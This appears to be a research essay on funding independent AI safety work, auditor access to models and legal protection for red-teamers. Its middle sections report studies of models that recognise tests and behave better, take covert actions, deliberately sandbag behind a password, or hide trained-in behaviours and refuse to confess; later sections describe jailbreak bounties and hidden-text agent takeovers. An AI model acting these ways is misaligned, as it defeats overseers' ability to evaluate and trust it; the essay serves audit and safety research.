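Most grants for independent AI safety research seem to come from a few charities, many of whose donors also hold shares in AI companies. Government schemes are smaller, and developers mostly give computing time or put money into funds that others run.

### Government schemes

The UK's Alignment Project, one of the largest government schemes for independent AI safety research, funds work on alignment. In its first round, the UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back the fund (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). A second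 round was due to open in summer 2026.

The institute has also run two smaller schemes. The Challenge Fund offered £5 million for work on misuse of AI and on keeping critical systems from failing (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The Systemic AI Safety Grants cover what happens when hospitals and energy grids come to depend on AI. The institute made 20 of these grants, worth about £4 million in total, and plans larger ones (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The three schemes add up to about £36 million ($48 million), not counting what the institute spends on its own testing. This total covers several rounds of grants, so it is not an annual budget.

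American public support is harder to add up, because much of it goes to AI research in general and some of it is computing time. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million of awards for safety research under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, run in partnership with the charity now called Coefficient Giving. The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers, data and models that began as a pilot in January 2024. A university team can use it to train a small model or study its inner workings, but it doesn't provide access to developers' unreleased models.

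California wants to build a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but researchers can't count on it yet. SB 53 of 2025 gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on how to build it, and even that planning depends on the legislature providing money.

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024. The institute also supports the Alignment Project, so adding its budget to the British figure would count some money twice. The EU funds AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, which ends in 2027 and covers all of science, so its total budget is a poor guide to how much reaches AI safety.

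### One round of grants, from call to award

The Alignment Project's first round ran from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Applicants used a government funding website, and the UK AI Security Institute first checked their eligibility and read an expression of interest, according to its *How to apply*. The institute wanted projects that would reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in 13 succeeded. The winners included mathematicians and economists as well as computer scientists. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won funding for its "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

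The average award was about £450,000. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official call, normally limited awards to £1 million but allowed more in some cases. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the project would also offer venture capital from private funders and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Venture capital suits start-ups that expect to sell something, so it is not an option for most academics or most people whose work is criticising AI companies.

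The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. A fund this slow can support new methods, but it can't pay for a pre-launch check on a particular model when a developer goes from first warning to release in 27 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Charities' calls for proposals sometimes give more detail about who judges. In Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed on 31 October 2026, the institute's staff read every proposal first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Applicants who get further may have to answer written questions or join a short call. The review takes about three months, and unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback. The judges look for projects that could reduce existential risk from AI and make real progress within one to three years.

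Foresight offers money, computing and office space, and strongly prefers people who will regularly work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. Its topic closest to auditing is AI insurance and open governance, part of a strand on how independent institutions can assess AI risk. Grants on that topic are among the smaller ones.

The grant agreement determines what a grant holder must publish more than the call for proposals does. Its most important clauses cover whether a funder sees the results early, whether it can ask for a delay, and whether the researcher may publish a finding that embarrasses it. These clauses matter particularly in a pooled fund such as the Alignment Project, because a grant holder could easily end up studying a model made by one of the contributors.

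### The charities

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Coefficient. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, including money for global health and animal welfare (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

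Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into another company's systems, operates on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. The first round of the Alignment Project was worth almost exactly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, and the institute divided it among 60 projects in eight countries.

Coefficient Giving invited technical research projects in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, but through its 2026 call, Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to start new initiatives.

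Another large source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. The fund and a sister programme have distributed more than $100 million using a system for choosing grants. The organisation behind Lightcone Commons, a newer platform for donors, helped build that system. Lightcone Commons has opened a version of it to other donors and completed a first round.

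Lightcone Commons tries to reduce free-riding among donors, who each gain by letting somebody else pay first. Donors on the platform who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $4 million and another $2 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. They also pay a 5% fee, here $15,000, of which $6,000 goes to the evaluators who recommended the project and $9,000 to the platform. Donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so the platform can't make anyone contribute.

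Smaller foundations often fund one subject at a time. Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures set aside about $10 million for their autumn 2026 funding call on middle powers, such as the UK and Canada. They see supplying independent evaluators as one role for such countries.

Charities may soon have more money than they can spend carefully. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a total Hazell expects to pass $1 billion soon. Each would then be responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year, or 33 to 67 grants of $500,000, and would also have to read the applications they reject. Hazell is arguing for more people to join the profession, so the estimate isn't neutral, but 80,000 Hours also warns that much of the new money could take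 years to hand out. A shortage of grantmakers probably favours organisations they already know, since one large renewal takes far less work than dozens of small grants to strangers.

### What developers give

Thinking Machines Lab's credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and filters that remove dangerous material from training data. The company had recently released two open-weight models of its own, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it stands to gain from the answers. The questions are still good ones, but a researcher who wants to check a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic will need other funding.

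OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is better for independence, because it goes into a common fund and the UK institute runs the competition.

Two bodies tied to developers hold or would hold much larger sums. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would hold 5% of Anthropic's shares, plus another 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. According to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, the fund still needed shareholders' approval after the company's stock-market listing.

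Neither Anthropic's proposed fund nor the foundation that controls OpenAI is an obvious source of money for outside checks. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) states that the company's safety research will stay in-house because it also has commercial value. The company suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, mainly citing workers who lose out to AI. The fund would also be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its grants would still be developer money. The same concern applies to grants from OpenAI's foundation.

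The schemes with published award sizes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Total | Size of award | Cash or kind | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27m, first round | Up to £1m, sometimes more | Cash, cloud credits, venture capital | Awards February 2026; second round due that summer | UK government |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Up to £200,000 | Cash | Launched 2025 | Government Technology |
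| Systemic AI Safety Grants | About £4m | Up to £200,000 | Cash | 20 awards reported March 2026 | Cummings |
| Middle Powers call | About $10m | Mostly $100,000 to $2m | Cash | Closed 23 October 2026 | Astralis Foundation |
| AI for Science & Safety Nodes | – | Typically $30,000 to $100,000 | Cash, computing, office space | Closed 31 October 2026 | Foresight Institute |
| Tinker grants | – | Up to $50,000 | Credits only | Announced 24 August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab |

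### How this compares with developers' spending

Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). At that rate, it lost the equivalent of Redwood's entire grant about every seven and a half hours. If "hundreds of millions" means between $200 million and $900 million, all the AI safety grants in Hazell's estimate equal 0.5% to 2% of that loss.

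The two figures measure different things. A loss is a company's costs minus its income, so Anthropic's total costs were higher than $42 billion, though losses can also include non-cash accounting charges. Hazell counts money directed by specialist grantmakers, which helps to start organisations and careers as well as paying for research. The total leaves out most government funding. Figures in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for a common fund imply that each leading developer was spending $20 billion to $100 billion a year on equipment and buildings alone.

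Developers spend most of their money on building models and serving customers, and outsiders don't need to match that spending to test the models. A comparison with developers' safety spending would be more useful, but neither figure lists it separately. The ratio shows how easily developers could outbid a nonprofit for staff and computing, but not that independent research needs to be 50 times larger.

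### The forecast of $40 billion a year

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, which he put at four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. His forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares on the stock market, which would make it much easier for staff and investors to sell them. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion a year, based on the valuations of leading American AI companies, in a calculation Pollard calls "napkin math".

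Anthropic has since listed but OpenAI has not, so only one of Berger's two conditions has been met. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and they were trading at $97.17 by the end of the day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

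Anthropic's wealth isn't yet available to charities. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The promised shares were worth about $150 billion when the market opened on the first day of trading and about $131 billion when it closed. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. When they can, the company will add to what some of them give. Olson reports that a programme for early employees matched donations at three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares became $4 million.

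The larger uncertainty is how much of this money will go to AI safety, let alone to people who check AI developers. The $40 billion covers every cause. If 2.5% of it went to AI safety, that $1 billion a year would be enough to reach the total Hazell expects. But Pollard found that charities working on other causes were also preparing for new money, including one that sends cash to poor households and another that studies the welfare of wild animals. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker focused on global health and poverty, to $1 billion. Rich donors also tend to give more slowly than they promise. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

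### If AI shares fell

Chen asks about a crash in which leading developers lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five people who commented on Chen's draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher. These are hunches rather than methodical forecasts, but a 10% chance is high enough for a charity to plan for.

Chen suspects that the exposure goes well beyond developers' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, because Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That deals with one conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, how much it can give away still depends on their value.

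Having several funders protects a research group much less than it appears to when the funders share this kind of exposure. Suppose a group gets a quarter of its budget from each of four donors, and each donor has a 10% chance of stopping. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance of losing all four is one in 10,000. If all four hold AI shares and would stop only because of the same crash, the chance is one in ten. Real donors fall somewhere in between, since some would keep giving from what they had left.

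The link would matter less if a crash came with a stall in AI progress, which Chen thinks is likely. But Chen also says the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. In that case, the rival's models would still need checking, and the people who had planned to pay for the checking with Anthropic shares would have lost much of their money.

Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. A group with three years' money in the bank could keep working after a crash while it looked for other support. Most Anthropic employees, though, cannot sell before the spring, and donors who expect the shares to keep rising will be tempted to wait longer.

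## What access to a model lets a researcher find out

A researcher with a grant can buy access to any model on sale and test it as a customer would. Deeper access, which usually requires the developer's permission, lets the researcher answer more questions but also exposes things the developer wants to protect.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a review of existing methods with no new experiments. They argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can find failures but can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. They also want auditors to state what access they had, since readers otherwise can't tell how far to trust a clean result.

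### Testing a model as a customer

A researcher with access to a chat window or an API (an interface through which programs send questions automatically) can find out how the product treats its users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this access the minimum for an informative audit. The tester examines the real system and can use the same test on models built in quite different ways.

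But customers can test a model only after its release, when it is too late to influence the decision to release it. Usage limits may also prevent them from running enough trials, and they cannot see what the model could do without its safeguards.

This kind of access adds little to the risk the developer already takes with every customer. The main risk is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on large numbers of the model's answers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risk of theft through this access as medium, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI developers, and Google supported the project.

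### How much a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. It passes any one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of a run with no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this 95% confidence.

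| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They hold only if the trials are independent, so a thousand rewordings of one question don't count as a thousand trials. The trials must be a random sample of real uses, whereas testers tend to pick questions they expect to cause trouble. A clean result on those questions is reassuring, but 3/n is then an upper limit on the failure rate for questions of that kind only. The tester must also notice every failure and test the same model, with the same safeguards, that the public will get.

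The last assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, or up to 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the calculation sets no limit, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that for such models a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety.

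### Switching off the safeguards

A tester with a helpful-only version of the model can find out what someone who got past the safeguards would gain. Running the same questions with the filters on and off shows how much protection the filters give.

If results are still improving as testers spend more on computing, OpenAI advises them to report the score as performance at that budget, "not as a measured capability ceiling".

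Sharing such a version is risky for the developer because a dishonest tester could use it in an attack. Someone could also steal an honest tester's notes on the safeguards' weaknesses.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class access to helpful-only versions as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate "outside-the-box" category. A system card that mentions only "black-box access" therefore leaves readers unsure which version of the model the testers had.

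### Reading the model's reasoning

When a model fails a task, its chain of thought can show whether it was unable to do the task, declined to do it, or had noticed that it was being tested. To find out whether noticing the test changed the model's behaviour, a tester has to edit the reasoning, not just read it.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 model behaves differently when it reasons about being in a test. When the researchers removed such reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The ordinary test therefore probably made o3 look better than it was. Apollo describes the experiment in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Both organisations want outsiders to have more access, but the experiment tested cause and effect directly, and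 OpenAI took part in it.

A model's full reasoning gives competitors more to copy than its answers do, so developers may prefer to show a summary. The full reasoning may also become less useful to researchers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition could push developers towards models that don't reason in readable language.

### Seeing the probabilities

A tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. If a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who saw only its answers would have to ask about 10,000 times to expect a single "yes". A tester with access to the probabilities can see that 1-in-10,000 chance after asking once. This works best for short answers, because the same longer answer can be worded in a vast number of ways.

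Sharing these probabilities risks revealing how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

### Training the model further

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. It can reveal whether a model has an ability it doesn't show when asked, including one it is hiding. Hiding an ability during a test is called "sandbagging".

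*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well testers could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and a second group had to find those two. The second group had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging.

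The second group then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training on a single correct example of a task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

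The scores don't mean much because they come from only five models and one team of testers. Recovering hidden ability is more useful, because a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what the model can do more than whether it was hiding something. But the group that made the models trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might be harder to expose.

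Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. The developer can limit the danger by training the model on its own servers and letting the tester query the trained model. OpenAI already offered customers this kind of fine-tuning for GPT-3.5.

### Looking inside

As a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. With access to the weights and activations, a researcher can check whether the model represents information that doesn't appear in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Someone who can only query the model has to try many conversations and look for flattery. If a researcher with full access finds no sign in the activations of whether the user is liberal or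 conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to match the user's politics.

Anthropic used this kind of access to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but its activations showed signs of awareness without any mention 6.5% of the time. If those 6.5% were spread evenly over 1,000 clean trials, discarding them would raise the limit only from 0.30% to 0.32%. But they may be concentrated in the scenarios that matter most, those that tempt a model to misbehave, because these are probably easier to recognise as tests than a request to fix a spreadsheet. When Anthropic suppressed the activity linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

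*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that deeper access does not always help. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and instilled each behaviour in four different ways. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

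The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which didn't examine the model's internals. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which it sent as plain text outside the usual chat format. This requires more access than a chat window gives, but the extra access didn't help without the second model to write the prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have.

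The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a better one might get more out of the same tools. Their usefulness also depends on the kind of problem. Flattery appears in ordinary answers, so varied questions will often find it, but when a model convincingly imitates a weaker one, its answers reveal little. In the sandbagging experiment, tools that read activations did better than questioning, although they also raised false alarms. I would therefore give auditors access to a model's internals mainly to check whether it is concealing something, and expect good questioning to find most other problems.

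Developers mainly fear that someone will copy the weights. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

### Training data, checkpoints and records of use

Researchers with access to training data can check what a model had the chance to learn, whether the developer's filters removed dangerous material, and whether test questions had leaked in. Outside researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Developers worry that disclosing their data could let competitors copy their methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest several levels of disclosure, from listing excluded topics, to reporting what share of the data could be dangerous, to letting evaluators run controlled searches.

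Earlier checkpoints let a researcher see when a behaviour appeared, and whether later training removed it or only taught the model to hide it. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness was 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. But early checkpoints aren't always easier to test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

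Checkpoints also matter because a model can do harm before its release. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Earlier testing requires the developer to give outside testers more versions that are unfinished and less protected, and to spend more staff time helping those testers.

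Evaluators also need time to use their access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

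Records of use show what a model has done in real work. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists records an investigator might want after an incident, including the prompts, the developer's instructions to the model, and the actions the model took with other software. With records of 10 million uses, a researcher could search for failures instead of estimating their frequency from 1,000 tests. The model would also be less likely to have identified the situation as a test. But someone still has to recognise the failures, and the records may contain customers' private data and the developer's unreleased work. Partly for this reason, some evaluators now ask to work inside the companies with employee-like access.

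### Giving access without giving away the model

A developer can give outsiders deeper access without handing over a copy of the weights. The simplest arrangement is a secure room at the developer's offices, where outsiders can work with the whole model but can't take anything away. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. A secure room gives auditors the most freedom, but they have to travel, and the developer has to find staff to supervise them.

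A restricted interface lets auditors work remotely. They submit an analysis, the developer's computers run it on the real model, and the auditors receive only the results. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model. Casper and colleagues call remote access "de facto white-box" if auditors can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Some results reveal enough to reconstruct part of the model, so the developer will want to refuse some requests. Casper and colleagues suggest that somebody should settle the resulting disputes. In 2024, designing an interface that was both flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

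These arrangements mostly protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a good system must also protect the evaluator's secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, could run a test on a model without showing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic technique, lets a developer prove that a statement about its model or data is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove, for example, that a published score came from a particular model, though this wouldn't show that the test was a good one. Charnock and colleagues judge that both techniques need to become more efficient on very large computations, and easier to operate, before anyone can rely on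 them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Ordinary security measures also remove much of the risk of giving testers access. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of what each tester did, and access only to what the test requires. They found some risk in every kind of access, so these measures are worthwhile even for testers who only ask the model questions.

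Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could study a developer's confidential training records and publish only a conclusion. This protects the developer's secrets, but readers have to trust the reviewer as well as the company.

### Why open-weight models are not a substitute

Researchers can study an open-weight model's activations and fine-tune it without asking permission. The sandbagging experiment and the main AuditBench results used versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can most easily invent methods, train new auditors and check each other's work on models like this.

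The results may not carry over to a closed model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although every group was built from the same Llama model and covered the same 14 hidden behaviours. A method's success rate could easily fall as much between Llama and a frontier model that a different company trained in secret.

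Open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, earlier checkpoints or records of use. A closed product also includes filters, tools and instructions the developer adds around the model. A researcher can use Llama to learn how to look for a hidden behaviour, but needs access to Claude or GPT-6 Astra to find out whether that model has it.

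## Legal protection for researchers who test without a contract

Anyone with an account can test Claude or GPT-6 Astra, but the terms of use forbid many of the tests that matter most for safety. A researcher who tries to bypass a model's safeguards to see whether they work is doing what an attacker does, and breaks the same rules. The developer can close the researcher's account and might sue. Evaluators who work under contract can negotiate protection, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, but a researcher without a contract has only the protection that the developer promises to everyone.

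The usual proposal is a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or loss of access.

### What the terms forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited some kind of "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would rule out research on how easily those guardrails fail. They also found no link for requesting the approval that OpenAI required for any national security or intelligence use. They read documents and did not interview researchers, so the study can't show how often developers enforce these rules.

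There is little evidence on enforcement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. But the paper also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

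The greater harm may be research that nobody starts. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers choose milder attacks, or study Meta's Llama on their own computers, where no one can suspend them. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do safety research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

### What the law adds

Researchers worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets round technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. The nearest example is OpenAI's allegation, when defending a copyright suit from the New York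 Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

A developer's promise not to sue doesn't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. For example, testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research.

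European law offers little more protection. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms, but Davidson and colleagues consider it unclear whether the act covers language models. Even if it did, access to data would not include permission to attack a model's safeguards. Laws that require developers to admit particular evaluators would not help researchers who test uninvited either.

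No American or EU law clearly protects uninvited safety testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a safe harbor like those security testers have. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbors, limited to people who follow established good practice.

### Two promises from developers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under the first, a legal one, a developer would treat research that followed its disclosure rules as authorised, waive any conflicting terms of use, and bring no claim under either American act. Researchers would have to leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

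The second commitment is technical, because researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them. The developer would hear appeals, reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake, and make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. To help distinguish researchers from attackers, universities and nonprofits could vouch for people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

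The protection a safe harbor gives depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, which makes the protection weakest for researchers whose findings embarrass the company. Of the seven developers in the study, only OpenAI had a safe harbor that explicitly covered academic research on model safety, and it had added this coverage after reading a draft of the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors in March 2024.

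HackerOne now offers companies a standard commitment to protect researchers, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith researchers from conflicting terms and agrees not to sue or report them. The statement's definition of research includes looking for an "unintended outcome", so it covers much more than security, and the company does not get sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. But the statement has no appeals process for suspended accounts, and it binds only the companies that adopt it. The field recording this protection was empty in the 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's HackerOne programme.

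### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI both run public bounties for ordinary security flaws but exclude jailbreaks from them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, its 2026 bounty rules, and several OpenAI policies, including those on the separate bounty it launched for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026) and on how it handles security reports (OpenAI, 2025).

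| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Reports welcome by email; rewards only in special programmes | Outside the public bounties; occasional private campaigns |
| Promise not to sue | Covers security research; Anthropic alone judges good faith | Covers security research and, in wording from 2024, research on "model issues" |
| Publishing a security flaw | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Not while OpenAI is working on a fix; timing then agreed |

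Anthropic's 2025 policy lists "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" among its exclusions. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. So although the company invites people to report jailbreaks, it does not clearly promise to protect them while they look for one. OpenAI's wording is better on this point, though it protects only research "conducted in accordance with this policy".

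OpenAI's safety bounty mostly covers agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. It pays for attacks in which hidden text takes over someone's agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. It counted Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reports. Only three of the eleven policies that addressed jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

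### Programmes for selected researchers

Researchers can get better terms by joining a developer's own programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions about biology. Members get free access to a version of the latest model with its current safeguards, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission to reveal any jailbreak they find, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

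OpenAI selects members for a network of outside testers and decides which of them to commission. CyberScoop reports that some members work as few as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a programme on safety and misuse, and to private bounties on particular dangers when OpenAI opens them.

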